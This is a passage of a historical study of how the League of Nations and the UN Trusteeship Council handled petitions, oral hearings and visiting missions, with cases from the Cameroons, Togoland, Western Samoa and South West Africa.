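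The other mission visited the British and French Cameroons from October to December, and the letters sent to it were harder to deal with. The mission declined to receive those sent through political organisations that France had dissolved, so they later reached New York, mostly in large packages. It received others, but there were too many to examine individually, and it took their contents into account only "to some extent". About 35,000 communications therefore awaited classification, although another passage in the survey gives the total as "more than thirty-three thousand". The Secretary-General asked the Council what to do with them, and the Council appointed a committee of Australia and India to study them.

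The Council acted on that committee's findings in mid-1956. It deferred letters about general problems to its next examination of conditions in the French Cameroons. For letters about incidents there in April and May 1955, it reaffirmed an earlier resolution on many similar petitions. About 630 communications with specific, personal complaints remained. The Council set 125 of them aside as "manifestly inconsequential" and told the Secretary-General to circulate 506 as petitions under the full procedure.

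The survey gives 629 as the number of specific complaints, but 125 and 506 add up to 631. The figure of 506 appears in two separate places, so the error is more likely to be in one of the others. Either way, roughly one letter in seventy became a petition with its own procedure. If the reported total of 2,624 is right, these packages alone produced nearly a fifth as many petitions as the Council had fully dealt with in its first nine years.

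### A filter or a necessity

The UN had to sort the petitions somehow. Reading each of the Cameroons letters for five minutes would have taken more than 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Writing a separate resolution on each of 200,000 slogans would have been absurd, and would have delayed petitions about unpaid wages or imprisoned relatives. Letters that express the same political view can have an effect without individual replies, because their writers mainly want the supervisor to know how many people agree with them.

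The delegates of 1947 had helped to create the difficulty by defining a petition as almost any document about a trust territory and telling the Secretary-General to circulate all of them. This generous rule was workable only while few people wrote. The Council later amended its rules to separate general questions from individual grievances and to let missions keep some letters for their own information. Makin and Garreau had been right that the Council would need to sort its petitions, but they had expected frivolous ones, and the large number that arrived in 1955 came largely from people stating a view on the future of their own country.

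Sorting can still filter out specific complaints, as the Cameroons letters show. If the Council had accepted the mission's general impression of its mail and left the packages unopened, nobody would have examined the specific complaints of some 500 people. The complaints were examined because the Secretary-General referred the problem to the Council and two governments, Australia and India, then went through the letters. The committee's composition also mattered, because Australia administered trust territories and India did not.

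The UN's system for screening petitions was much better than the League's, under which mandatory powers could withhold petitions before the League saw them. Members of the Trusteeship Council sorted the petitions into categories set out in its rules and recorded what they did with each group. Critics could dispute their decisions, and historians can find where the numbers don't match.

The procedure most disadvantaged people whose complaints were political. It gave the most individual attention to grievances that an administering authority could settle without changing how it governed, such as a dismissal or a disputed plot of land, and the least to demands for unity, elections or an end to the trust, which challenged the trustee most directly. In Togoland the damage was limited, because the mission had gone there to find out what people wanted and could report on it. In the Cameroons the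 political letters became background to a routine examination in which the trustee answered the questions. The Council could have reduced the damage with little effort by publishing a count of the letters on each side, with a few typical examples, and asking the trustee to respond to them.

The overload eased as territories left the trusteeship system and the number of petitions fell. British Togoland joined Ghana in 1957, the French Cameroons and French Togoland became independent in 1960, and the British Cameroons was divided between Nigeria and Cameroon in 1961. Most of the increase in petitions had come from these territories. By July 1962 Somaliland, Tanganyika, Western Samoa and Ruanda-Urundi had also left the system, leaving three of the eleven trust territories of the mid-1950s: New Guinea, Nauru and the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. The Council abolished its petitions committee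 in the early 1960s.

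## Speaking to the supervisor in person

In an oral hearing, a petitioner appears before the supervisor, makes a statement and answers questions. The Permanent Mandates Commission never granted one. The United Nations allowed hearings from 1947, but petitioners had no right to a hearing and had to ask each time.

Supervisors who hear a petitioner can ask about anything in the petition that is vague or doubtful, instead of guessing or relying on the trustee to explain it. The petitioner can also respond to the trustee's account. If the hearing is public, journalists and other governments hear the complaint from the person who made it.

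An exchange in New York on 8 December 1947 shows the problem with hearing only from the trustee. Costa Rica's delegate asked New Zealand to explain Samoans' complaints that hospitals treated them worse than Europeans. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947), New Zealand's representative, Laking, thought the complaints went back to one or two isolated incidents some years earlier, and said there was no discrimination now. He may have been right, but no Samoan was present to say when the incidents had happened or whether there had been others.

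### The League's refusal

The Mandates Commission discussed hearings at three of its sessions between 1923 and 1926. In June 1926 it told the League Council that it could not always judge a petition from the papers, and that a hearing might then seem "indispensable". The Commission did not propose a hearing for every petitioner, and it made no formal recommendation because it wanted to know the Council's views first.

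Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, strongly opposed the idea when the Council met that September. *Mandate Problems* (1926), a newspaper report from Geneva, conveyed his alarm but mistakenly described the proposal as a right to petition, which inhabitants already had. Chamberlain also disliked a long questionnaire that the Commission wanted the mandatory powers to answer, and feared that the governments of the territories were losing their power. The Council decided to consult the mandatory powers. According to Hansard (1926), he told the House of Commons in November that Britain had replied after discussing the matter with the prime ministers of the Dominions concerned.

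All the mandatory powers opposed hearings. The 1945 League of Nations account summarises their reasons. The first was that hearings would make the Commission look like a court. The powers said that a representative of the mandatory power would have to attend and the two sides would argue in front of the Commission, which would be contrary to the nature of the mandates system.

But hearing petitioners would not have made the Commission a court, because courts give binding rulings and the Commission could still only have advised the Council. Other advisory bodies hear opposing witnesses without becoming courts. New Zealand itself soon appointed a royal commission to take evidence on unrest in Samoa. Petitions were also disputes even when their authors were absent, and the Commission already questioned one party, the accredited representative, in person.

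A better argument for this objection is that hearings might have deprived the Commission of its best-informed witnesses. The Commission depended on the mandatory powers' cooperation and had persuaded several of them to send the officials who actually ran the territories. A governor who expected to face his accusers in Geneva might have stayed away. This is a good reason not to hold hearings routinely, but a weaker reason to refuse one when the governor's answers have left the Commission unable to decide.

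The powers also feared that hearings would weaken the authority they needed to govern. This fear had some basis, because a hearing challenged a governor more directly than a letter did. A man whom the governor could fine or banish would accuse him to his face, then go home and tell people about it. But many petitions were about whether a governor was using his authority properly, so the Commission could not assume that protecting that authority was good for the inhabitants. The Commission could also have reduced the risk by hearing petitioners in private.

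Another fear was that hearings would attract people who cared more about causing disorder than about putting things right, and some of them would certainly have come. In a separate opinion published with the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), the British judge Hersch Lauterpacht accepted that "fanatics and seekers for self-advertisement" might abuse hearings. But he pointed out that they could abuse written petitions too, and that abuse of petitions was harder to correct. At a hearing, the supervisor can ask petitioners how they know what they claim.

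Finally, the powers said that in countries with rules on petitions, petitioners did not generally have a right to a hearing. Even if this was true, it was a poor comparison, because a British voter whose petition failed could go to a member of Parliament or vote against the government, and a Tanganyikan could do neither. Besides, the Commission had asked only whether it could hold a hearing when it needed more information, not for petitioners to have a right to one.

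On 7 March 1927 the Council accepted the powers' objections and found "no occasion to modify the procedure". But its rapporteur wrote that the Council could decide on an exceptional procedure for a particular case if the usual methods could not produce the necessary information.

Members of the Commission could still meet petitioners privately, and generally thought this acceptable if they did so as individuals. A petitioner who could afford to travel to Geneva might tell his story to several of the people who would judge it. But these conversations were a bad substitute for a hearing, even from the mandatory power's point of view, because its representative was not there to correct mistakes and the Commission had no official record of what the petitioner had said. Lauterpacht noted drily that people had later drawn "fine psychological distinctions" between how members' minds were influenced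 outside the Commission and how they were formed inside it.

### The Samoan petition of 1928

Western Samoa tested the decision the following year. New Zealand had governed the islands since the First World War, and many Samoans had bitter memories of the 1918 influenza epidemic, which killed about 8,000 people in eight weeks. They blamed the New Zealand military for handling it badly. *A Goodwill Mission?* (Amaama, 2019) describes the Mau, the resistance movement that emerged in 1926, and the laws it wanted New Zealand to repeal. One of these, from 1922, allowed the administrator to banish people from their villages and cancel chiefs' titles.

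Olaf Frederick Nelson, a part-Samoan merchant born in the islands, was one of the Mau's leaders. The administrator, Sir George Richardson, deported him for five years. Nelson petitioned the League about his deportation and held a power of attorney to represent Samoans who had signed a much larger petition. In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva*, he wrote that 7,982 of about 8,500 adult male taxpayers had signed it. If his figures are right, that is about 94 per cent.

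Nelson went to Geneva for the Commission's session in June 1928. Sir James Parr, New Zealand's representative, had given the Commission his account of Samoa the previous autumn, and Nelson wrote a commentary on what he considered Parr's misstatements. He gave a copy to every member and asked for a hearing so that the Commission could listen to both sides. The Commission refused and would not let him attend even as a spectator. But Parr attended, and brought Richardson to help him, though the petitioners accused Richardson of causing the unrest. Both men gave further evidence on the disputed points.

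Nelson blamed the system, which let the League hand over something close to sovereign power over a people without giving them a hearing. He did not think anyone in Geneva was personally to blame, since he understood that the Council had forbidden the Commission to hear anyone except the mandatory powers' representatives.

The Commission completely rejected the petitions in its report to the Council, which Newton Rowe, one of the petitioners, reprinted in his book *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*. The Commission found no proof of any important charge and no evidence of a breach of the mandate. It praised Richardson's patience, though it wondered whether he had always shown "sufficient psychological insight". It said that it "cannot too strongly condemn the action of Mr. Nelson" and his associates, who seemed to have acted more from personal ambition and interest than for the public good. It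 thought they had used unworthy means to work on "an impressionable people". The Commission described the people behind the mass petition only as "a certain number of natives".

The Commission had other sources besides Richardson's account. New Zealand had sent it the royal commission's report, with the evidence, and it also had Nelson's commentary. Its members spent several sittings on the case. They might have reached the same view of the administration after hearing Nelson, and he might have made a poor witness.

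The Commission's judgement of Nelson's motives is much harder to defend. Meeting a man helps in judging whether he is sincere, but the Commission refused to meet Nelson and then condemned him in a published document. It also said that Samoans had shown no worrying signs of discontent before Nelson and his associates began their campaign. Yet an earlier movement had demanded a greater part in government in 1908, under German rule, and the epidemic had caused anger at New Zealand years before the Mau. Nelson could have told the Commission about both. He could also have explained how he collected the signatures, which it needed to know before treating nearly all the country's taxpayers as his dupes.

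The opening the rapporteur left in 1927 did not help him, because it applied only when the usual methods could not provide the necessary information, and the Commission evidently felt well informed. A body that has listened to one side at length can easily feel well informed, so it is badly placed to judge whether it needs to hear the other.

The report gives some support to the mandatory powers' fears about authority. The Commission had been told that the unrest would probably continue until the League reached a decision, which suggests that the appeal to Geneva was itself prolonging the dispute. It replied that New Zealand alone was responsible for law and order, and trusted that Samoans would regain confidence in the administration once they realised that Nelson had misled them. Their confidence did not return. In 1929 New Zealand police killed several chiefs during a peaceful Mau demonstration,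 and the movement continued until 1936, when a new Labour government in New Zealand repealed the laws against it and let Nelson come home.

### South West Africa and the Court

The question of hearings came up again in the 1950s, when South Africa refused to accept that the United Nations had taken over the League's supervision of South West Africa. In 1953 the General Assembly set up a Committee on South West Africa to do the work of the old Mandates Commission. South Africa would not send it reports, forward petitions or comment on them.

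When an inhabitant wrote directly to New York, the Secretary-General asked the writer to send the petition through South Africa. If it had not arrived by that route after two months, the Committee treated it as validly received. But this gave the Committee only the petitioner's account, which it often could not check. The Committee asked the Assembly whether it could hear petitioners in person, and in December 1955 the Assembly referred the question to the International Court of Justice.

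The difficulty came from the Court's 1950 opinion. To avoid giving South Africa heavier duties than it had accepted, the Court had said that UN supervision should not "exceed that which applied under the Mandates System" and should follow the League's procedure "as far as possible". The League had never held a hearing, so hearings seemed to go beyond the League's supervision.

On 1 June 1956 the Court decided by eight votes to five that hearings of petitioners were permissible. The majority reasoned that the overriding purpose of the 1950 opinion was to keep supervision effective, and that no sentence in it should be read against that purpose unless the wording was clear. The League Council had created the right of petition in 1923 to make its supervision more effective. Since it could create that right and regulate its use, it could also have authorised hearings, whether or not it ever did.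 The General Assembly had inherited the Council's authority, and nothing required the system to stay as it was when the League ended in 1946.

The majority also denied that hearings would add to South Africa's burden. It reasoned that without them, the Committee might sometimes have to believe a petition it could not test, which would not benefit a mandatory power. The words "as far as possible" left room for practical adjustments, which South Africa's refusal to cooperate had made necessary. The Court allowed hearings only if the petitioners had already sent a written petition and the Assembly was satisfied that hearings were necessary for effective supervision.

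Lauterpacht voted with the majority but disagreed with much of its reasoning. He took the supervision that "applied" under the League to mean supervision the League had actually carried out. If the word covered everything the Council might have done, the limit in the 1950 opinion would mean almost nothing. He also did not accept that hearings were a favour to South Africa, because that assumed most petitions were fraudulent. He thought hearings made supervision stricter and would have exceeded the limit if South Africa had been sending reports and petitions as it should.

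In his view, however, the limit applied to supervision as a whole. South Africa had withheld annual reports and its own comments on petitions, and hearings would replace only part of what was missing, so overall supervision would still be less than under the League. He added that a government should not be able to reject an opinion and then rely on the parts that suited it. South Africa had done this in the Fourth Committee in 1955, when it cited the 1950 opinion against hearings.

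The five dissenting judges, led by Vice-President Badawi, considered only the question the Assembly had asked, whether hearings were consistent with the 1950 opinion. They thought the opinion had preserved the League's practice as it stood, which did not include hearings. South Africa's refusal to cooperate came after 1950, so it could not change what the opinion had meant. The Assembly might decide that the refusal justified departing from the opinion, but that decision would be partly political and was not for the Court to make. Badawi also thought the rapporteur's 1927 report still allowed the Assembly to hear a petitioner in a particular case, as long as it did not hand the decision to a committee.

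At the other extreme, the Soviet judge, Kojevnikov, considered hearings an "indefeasible" right of the territory's people and wanted no conditions at all.

The dissenters argued more persuasively about the meaning of "applied". But their reading would have let South Africa escape its duties under the mandate while keeping the League's limits on supervision. Lauterpacht avoided this result without straining the word's meaning, and his reasoning seems the most convincing.

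If the majority opinion was right, nothing in the Covenant or the mandates had prevented the League Council from letting Nelson speak. Lauterpacht thought this power had little practical value, because under the unanimity rule the Council could have used it only with the consent of the governments that opposed hearings.

### Hearings in the Trusteeship Council

For trust territories, rule 80 of the United Nations rules of 1947 allowed the Trusteeship Council to hear a petitioner who wanted to support or explain a petition already sent in writing. The speaker had to keep to the subject of the petition. In exceptional cases the Council could also hear someone who had not sent a written petition, provided that both the Council and the administering authority knew the subject beforehand.

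Under Rules 87 to 91, a petitioner could send a request for a hearing directly to the Secretary-General, who had to tell the Council's members promptly unless it concerned a strategic area. If the request went through the administering authority, that authority had to pass it on promptly. Visiting missions could listen to people in the territories, but had to give the local authority a copy of the record. The Council could also appoint one or more of its members to take an oral petition, and could meet in public or in private to examine what people had said.

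The Trusteeship Council's rules on oral hearings answered the League's old objections fairly well. The trustee had notice of the subject and could send a representative who knew the territory, so no petitioner could take it by surprise. But rule 80 provided only that the Council "may" hear petitioners, so it had no duty to do so. The rules also required the United Nations to pay for visiting missions' travel but made no provision for a petitioner's fare to New York.

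The Ewe people of West Africa, divided by colonial borders, were among the first to use the new procedure. The All Ewe Conference (1947) sent the United Nations a written petition dated 9 August that year. Its representative, Sylvanus Olympio, later the first president of independent Togo, spoke to the Council on 8 December, at the same meeting where Laking answered questions about Samoa. According to the shot list for a film of the occasion, the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council 2nd Session* (2017), the Council's president introduced Olympio and asked him to present his case. Speaking in French and English, Olympio argued that the two parts of Eweland should be united under one administration. Khalidy of Iraq, who had argued for direct petitions that spring, then asked him about unification.

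Nelson was not even allowed to watch the Commission's meetings in Geneva. Nineteen years later, Olympio made his case in front of a film camera. Both governments he was asking to change their policy were members of the body he addressed, and each had a vote on its response.

Julius Nyerere, president of the Tanganyika African National Union, which campaigned for self-government, spoke to the UN Trusteeship Council in 1955, while it was examining Britain's annual report on Tanganyika. According to a Council record, it also heard Sir Charles Phillips, chairman of the Tanganyika Unofficial Members' Organisation, at that session. The Council finished hearing Phillips and questioning the British representative before it began its general debate, so members could take the petitioners' statements into account when they gave their own views.

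Nyerere returned in 1957 with Marealle II, the paramount chief of the Chagga people. Both men sat at the Council table with the British representative. According to the United Nations record, Nyerere was pleased that he no longer had to speak alone. Marealle's presence helped, because a single petitioner from a party was easier to dismiss than a party leader and a chief together.

Hearings were rare. In its four regular sessions of 1955 and 1956, the Trusteeship Council granted six requests for hearings and refused eight, according to the United Nations survey of practice under Article 87. Over the same sessions, it disposed of 956 written petitions under its full procedure.

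| Requests for a hearing, 1955–56 | Number | What the Council decided |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of trust territories, on general questions already before the Council | 6 | Granted |
| Petitioners from the French Cameroons | 3 | Refused; the Council suggested they speak to the next visiting mission |
| An organisation in British Togoland that wanted a lawyer from outside the territory to speak for it | 1 | Refused by 7 votes to 4, with 1 abstention |
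| A petitioner from the French Cameroons who asked the Council to reconsider an earlier refusal | 1 | Refused on a tie, 6 votes to 6 |
| Political organisations in the French Cameroons that France had dissolved | 3 | Refused by 7 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions |

All six successful requests were about general questions. The hearings partly made up for the Council's practice of not answering written petitions on such questions separately. Someone who came to New York with a political demand could at least make sure members heard it before they discussed the territory. The Council heard five of the six alongside the annual reports. The sixth, from the French Cameroons, came a session too late for that, and the Council adopted a separate resolution with recommendations to France.

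Seven of the eight refusals also concerned the French Cameroons, where the dispute between the trustee and its opponents was especially bitter. The suggestion to wait for a visiting mission saved three people an expensive journey. But the mission that arrived that October received too many letters to examine individually, so it was poorly suited to considering a complicated grievance.

In the Togoland case the majority understandably worried about setting a precedent that would be hard to control, since lawyers and campaigners in New York could have offered to speak for petitioners all over the world. Yet a lawyer already living nearby might have been the only spokesman a poor organisation could afford. The rule against outsiders kept out some people with no real connection to a territory, but it also made the cost of travel matter more.

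The tied vote shows how the Council's balanced membership could hurt petitioners, because a petitioner who had persuaded half the Council got the same answer as one who had persuaded nobody.

Trustees could also argue against a hearing before it took place. In June 1950 a committee considered a request for a hearing from J. E. Albert Togney of the French Cameroons, with France's special representative, Laurentie, taking part. According to the UN Trusteeship Council record, Togney claimed to speak for the territory's Representative Assembly, but Laurentie said he had no authority to do so and pointed out that a visiting mission had just reported. It was fair to question whether Togney represented anyone, but the committee could have asked him at a hearing. Instead, the government he wanted to complain about answered for him.

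### Why petitioners went to the Fourth Committee

Petitioners who expected little from the Trusteeship Council could try the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where the administering authorities had too few votes to block a hearing. Petitioners also reached a much larger audience there, including the governments of former colonies.

The Committee became important enough to compete with the Council. Scartozzi (2017), in *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time*, a history of the Committee's hearings, found that the Assembly several times heard petitioners from trust territories before the Council could consider their cases. According to the United Nations survey, these hearings were the Assembly's only direct supervision of trust territories in the mid-1950s. It left the rest to the Council and discussed the Council's reports.

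The Assembly could also put pressure on the Council. Late in 1954 it passed a resolution on hearings for petitioners from the French Cameroons, and a Trusteeship Council record shows it on the Council's agenda early the next year. A petitioner could therefore use one body to get the attention of the other. Some, such as Kirilo Japhet of Tanganyika in 1952, spoke to both.

Olympio took the Ewe case to the Fourth Committee in 1952. He said new regulations had made contact between the two halves of his people almost impossible from 1940. According to the French version of the United Nations record, he called the problem simple: a million people with the same language, customs and culture wanted to live together in peace. Britain's delegate, Sir Alan Burns, had already circulated his government's views on a visiting mission's report about the question. The English version records him saying that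 he might speak at greater length after hearing the petitioners and the Committee's comments. Under the League, petitioners had stayed outside while the mandatory power's representative spoke in Geneva.

By December 1956 the Committee was hearing several sides of the same dispute. *Future of British and French Togoland Trust Territories* (1956), a bulletin from that month, lists Olympio and three other African politicians who had come to New York for the debate on Togoland. One was the finance minister of the neighbouring Gold Coast, and another led a Togoland party. On 5 December the Committee voted by 58 to none, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution to end the trusteeship over British Togoland. The hearings were only one influence on that vote, since the people there had already voted on their future in a plebiscite that May.

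The Committee did not grant every request either. It had refused to hear a lawyer from outside a territory, and the Council's majority cited that refusal when it did the same. The Committee's larger membership also did not help petitioners who could not get to New York. Scartozzi reports that most people in the remaining colonies cannot pay for the trip today. Many of those who speak belong to organisations already based in the United States, and some told him that member states had paid their expenses. His evidence is recent, but the journey from Lomé or Dar es Salaam was hardly easier in the 1950s. Accepting a government's money also gave opponents a reason to doubt a petitioner's independence.

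Hearings later spread beyond the trust territories. Portugal refused to report on its African colonies, and in 1961 Senegal proposed that the Fourth Committee hear people from them instead. The argument was much like Lauterpacht's on South West Africa, that a government which withholds information should not be able to stop others from supplying it. Britain, France and Portugal objected that the Charter provided for petitions only from trust territories. The Committee approved the proposal by 78 votes to 5, with one abstention, and soon heard two representatives of a liberation movement from Portuguese Guinea and Cape Verde. Australia had voted in favour because it believed this was a special case that would set no precedent, but the Committee went on to hear petitioners from other colonies and still does.

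## Visiting missions

Petitioners choose the subject of a hearing, so the supervising body learns only about things that someone has dared to report and known how to report. Inspectors who visit the territory can question a frightened clerk in private, or notice that a district has no secondary school even if nobody there has thought to complain. They can also meet people who cannot write a petition or pay for a trip to New York.

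The Permanent Mandates Commission never inspected a mandate. The Trusteeship Council sent its first mission, to Western Samoa, within months of starting work.

### The League's debate over Palestine

At the League's first Assembly, in 1920, Haiti's delegate proposed that each mandatory power send a "mission of control" to its territories every year. Its members would question the inhabitants about the administration and report to the League Council. According to the 1945 League of Nations account, they would be members of the mandatory power's own parliament where possible. Opposition members might have been willing to embarrass their government, but they would still have answered to the mandatory power's voters. The historian A. J. Toynbee discussed going further, with an international inspectorate independent of the mandatory powers and answerable only to the Commission. The League adopted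 neither idea.

The Commission debated visits in 1925, when it received a petition from the executive committee of the Palestine Arab Congress. The rapporteur, the Commission's Spanish member, thought the official explanations did not contain enough information. The petitioners had suggested a visit to Palestine, and he asked his colleagues to consider one, at a time to be agreed with the League Council.

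The Italian chairman was in favour. He believed the Commission could ask the Council to send people to any territory it needed to know more about, and that such visits would benefit the mandatory power and the inhabitants as well as the Commission. The Portuguese member noted that the Council had just sent commissioners to Greece and Bulgaria over a dispute between them, and argued that if it could do so in two countries not under mandate, it could certainly do so in one that was. The comparison was imperfect, because the commissioners had gone to settle a quarrel between two governments, while a mission to Palestine would have examined how one government ruled. But a mandatory power governed on the League's behalf, so the League had a better claim to examine its work than it had in a sovereign state.

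The Dutch vice-chairman agreed in principle that a right to make local inquiries would strengthen the system, but he had practical doubts. He thought an inquiry could not be limited to the petitioners' complaints and would spread to the whole of British policy. He could not imagine a mandatory power submitting to that, especially in a disturbed country where its prestige would suffer. He also warned against expecting too much from the results.

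The British member called the proposal "quite impracticable". In his view, it would turn the Commission into a court of inquiry with the mandatory power as defendant. He could imagine an inquiry into a specific point, such as a disputed frontier or a punitive operation, but thought the Council should choose who carried it out. He added that few members could make the journey.

The Swiss member, who had already been to Palestine privately, said the visit had entirely changed his point of view and hoped that other members would go. Yet he opposed an official visit, because merely proposing one would cause "an explosion of feeling". His experience gave colleagues who had never been to Palestine reason to distrust their own opinions of it. His objection concerned the effect on the public and did not address whether members needed to see the place.

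The Commission could not agree to ask for a right of inspection, and did not think it could inspect without the Council's permission. It told the Council it doubted whether it could advise properly on so complicated a subject from documents alone, even with the accredited representative there to explain them. The Council's rapporteur replied that the Commission was "acting under certain limitations" and need only give its best judgement on the information it had. The Commission dealt with the petition on that basis the following year.

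At its next session the Commission explained more generally that it had difficulty supervising the mandatory powers and helping them at the same time. It wrote that it would naturally propose a visit or a local inquiry in every difficult case if it had only to supervise, but that helping alone would mean encouraging the powers lavishly and keeping its criticisms to itself. This accounts for the Commission's caution, but a visit can help a government as well as check on it, as the Italian chairman had said about Palestine.

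The League Council did send people to mandated territories in exceptional cases. Between 1924 and 1937 it took six such decisions:

- In 1924 it appointed a commission to gather facts about the frontier between Iraq and Turkey.
- In 1930 it entrusted a commission with the rights and claims of Jews and Muslims at the Wailing Wall.
- In 1931 it sent a commission to study the frontier between Iraq and Syria, and in 1932 it arranged for another to mark the line on the ground.
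- In 1936 it sent three observers to the Sanjak of Alexandretta, a district of Syria, and in 1937 it appointed a commission to run elections there.

All six commissions concerned the Middle East, and in most cases the parties to a dispute had brought it to the Council themselves. None of the commissions had the job of judging how a mandatory power governed. The Council also bypassed the Mandates Commission in nearly every case. It did ask the Mandates Commission whether the proposed border between Syria and Iraq served the interests of the two territories. The Mandates Commission answered that it had only the inquiry's report to go on and had found nothing in it to show that the border did not. Italy's representative on the Council thought this entirely fair, since only the commissioners who had been to the border could take responsibility for a firm opinion.

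### How a mission worked

Article 87 of the UN Charter allowed the Trusteeship Council to visit trust territories, but only at times agreed with the administering authority. A mission could therefore never arrive unannounced, and a governor always had time to prepare for it.

The United Nations survey of practice under Article 87 describes a settled routine by the mid-1950s. The Council sent missions to East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific in turn, one region a year, so a territory could expect a visit about once every three years. The Council asked four of its member governments, two that administered trust territories and two that did not, to nominate one person each, and then confirmed the nominations. UN staff travelled with the mission, and local officials assisted it in each territory.

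| Mission | Members from administering states | Members from other states | Days in the territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togoland, 1955 | Australia, United States | India (chair), Syria | British Togoland 16, French Togoland 19 |
| Cameroons, 1955 | Belgium, United States | Haiti (chair), China | British Cameroons 17, French Cameroons 32 |
| Pacific, 1956 | United Kingdom (chair), Belgium | Guatemala, India | Pacific Islands 28, New Guinea 35, Western Samoa 13 |

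Nobody on these missions inspected a territory that his own government ran. The one partial exception was the British chairman of the Pacific mission, which also visited Nauru, a territory Britain held jointly with Australia and New Zealand.

Rule 96 of the Council's procedure made members of a visiting mission responsible only to the Council during the mission, but most of them were diplomats from their countries' delegations to the Council. A member might write a report independently in the autumn and then have to speak about it on his government's instructions in the spring.

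The Council gave each mission broad terms of reference and asked for a report on each territory as soon as practicable, with any recommendations its members wished to make. Under rule 99, the trustee and the other Council members received the report as soon as the mission had adopted it. The public had to wait another two to four weeks, as the mission decided. The trustee then wrote its observations. Britain had already done this for a mission to Tanganyika in 1948, when its UN delegation sent the Secretary-General a memorandum of detailed comments for the Council's members.

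The Council discussed the mission's report and the trustee's written observations when it next examined the trustee's annual report on the territory, so the mission's findings could influence the conclusions it adopted at that session. It also passed a resolution that took note of the mission's report, invited the trustee to consider its conclusions carefully, and ordered the report and observations to be printed together. This was fair to the trustee, because readers in the territory would see its reply alongside the criticism, but the inhabitants had no equivalent chance to comment on what the mission had written about them.

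### Samoa asks for self-government

The 1947 mission to Western Samoa came before this routine existed, and it began with a petition. On 28 October 1946 New Zealand gave the United Nations a draft agreement to turn its mandate over the islands into a trusteeship. Two days later its administrator showed the draft to the *Fautua*, the three high chiefs who advised him, and to the Legislative Council. One chief complained that Samoans should have seen a document affecting Samoa's future earlier. A member of the Legislative Council said that foreign powers had divided Samoa in 1899 and handed the western islands to New Zealand in 1919, both times without asking the people, and that the same thing was happening again.

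The Samoans insisted on consulting the country, so the administrator called a *fono*, or council, of district representatives, which met on 13 November. He handed out 180 copies of the draft agreement in Samoan and explained it, and New Zealand's officials then left the Samoans to discuss it alone for four days. When the officials returned on 18 November, the *fono* gave them a petition to the United Nations. The administrator and an envoy of New Zealand's prime minister spent that day and the next two trying to persuade the *fono* that the agreement and the petition were compatible, but it would not accept the agreement.

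The Samoans asked for self-government, with New Zealand acting as their "Protector and Adviser", as Britain did for the nearby kingdom of Tonga. They also asked to meet the people of Eastern Samoa, which the United States owned, to discuss the division of the islands. The signatories included all three *Fautua*, the four Samoan members of the Legislative Council, and 98 district representatives.

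New Zealand was open about all of this. On 23 November Berendsen, who would later argue in the Trusteeship Council for sending petitions through the trustee, told a General Assembly committee that the Samoans did not want any agreement and that this should surprise nobody. The Assembly still approved the agreement on 13 December. New Zealand forwarded the petition in January, and on 22 April 1947 Berendsen asked the Council to investigate it in Samoa. The other members agreed unanimously, and the Council sent a mission that year. This was a change from 1928, when the Mandates Commission kept Nelson out of its meetings.

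Sayre, the Council's American president, led the mission. Ryckmans of Belgium and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator, joined him. Cruz-Coke replaced Khalidy of Iraq, who could not go. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist from Stanford University, advised them. Their secretary was Peter Anker, who had written the League's 1945 study of the mandates and its account of the failed attempt to visit Palestine.

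### Eight weeks in the islands

The mission's report (United Nations, 1947) describes the visit in detail. A UN official went three weeks ahead to make arrangements with New Zealand. The members spent several days in Wellington, where they met Prime Minister Peter Fraser and scholars who knew Samoa. They reached the islands on 4 July 1947. Two New Zealand officials travelled with them and stayed in Apia, the capital, for most of the visit.

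For two weeks the mission interviewed officials, chiefs, missionaries and European residents, many of them in private. It spent two days in Tonga to see the system the petitioners had mentioned. It then toured the two main islands for ten days on foot and by car, boat and canoe, holding public meetings in the main villages. Cruz-Coke went home three weeks before Sayre and Ryckmans, who left on 28 August after almost eight weeks in a country of about 72,000 people.

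In every district but one, orators at the public meetings said that all Samoans supported the petition. People came wearing the blue-and-white cloth of the Mau, the resistance movement that New Zealand had once tried to suppress. In private, many Europeans and some Samoans told the mission that a large number of people, perhaps a majority, wanted self-government later rather than at once. They feared that a sudden transfer would revive old rivalries between the leading families.

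The mission treated these private witnesses with caution, because a number of the Samoans among them worked for the administration or had other ties to it, which made them less reliable judges of public opinion. But the mission also knew that public unanimity proved little. By Samoan custom, once leaders had fully discussed and settled a question, anyone who disagreed kept silent when they announced the result. Only the district of Falealili dissented publicly. Its three representatives had signed the petition in November, but in July they joined their neighbours in telling the mission that self-government should wait until people had more education. The mission's members could not agree on how many Samoans held this view, but they agreed that the opposition had little political weight and concerned only the timing of self-government.

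The written petition could not have revealed any of this. A hearing in New York probably would not have either, since the petitioners would have sent the same leaders who spoke at the public meetings.

The members also found that councils of chiefs were keeping order in the villages, enforcing curfews and seeing that children went to school. Nobody had complained about this arrangement, which operated almost entirely outside the official system of government. The administration tolerated the councils but otherwise ignored them. The mission saw their work as good evidence that Samoans could run local affairs, and it recommended giving the councils legal recognition.

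Other grievances concerned a village's poor water supply, unpaid compensation for trees the authorities had cut down to build a military road, and the whole education system. Some New Zealand officials strongly criticized their own administration, which they could hardly have done in an annual report.

The mission was less convincing on why the Samoans had rejected the trusteeship agreement. It thought they had not studied the terms, because the agreement expressly promised progress towards self-government and the mandate had not. Yet the leaders had held a translation for several days, and their petition acknowledged that the agreement was an improvement on the mandate. The agreement let New Zealand set the pace, so people who wanted to govern themselves soon could have understood it and still refused it. In the mission's favour, later witnesses suggested that many Samoans would have accepted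 gradual progress if they had believed that self-government was certain to follow.

News that a mission with the power to recommend changes was coming also affected the opinions its members had come to assess. The petition called self-government an "ultimate aim". One Samoan told the members, "There is no to-morrow, only to-day," but according to the mission, the demand for immediate self-government took shape only after people heard that the United Nations was sending someone.

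### What the mission recommended

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet take full responsibility for a modern government without outside help. It also thought they could learn only by governing, and that giving them too little power was more dangerous than giving them too much. It proposed a new Government of Western Samoa under a Council of State, in which the three *Fautua* would sit with a New Zealand high commissioner. Samoans would have an absolute majority in a new legislature. New Zealand would keep control of the constitution, defence, foreign relations and currency, and could veto any law.

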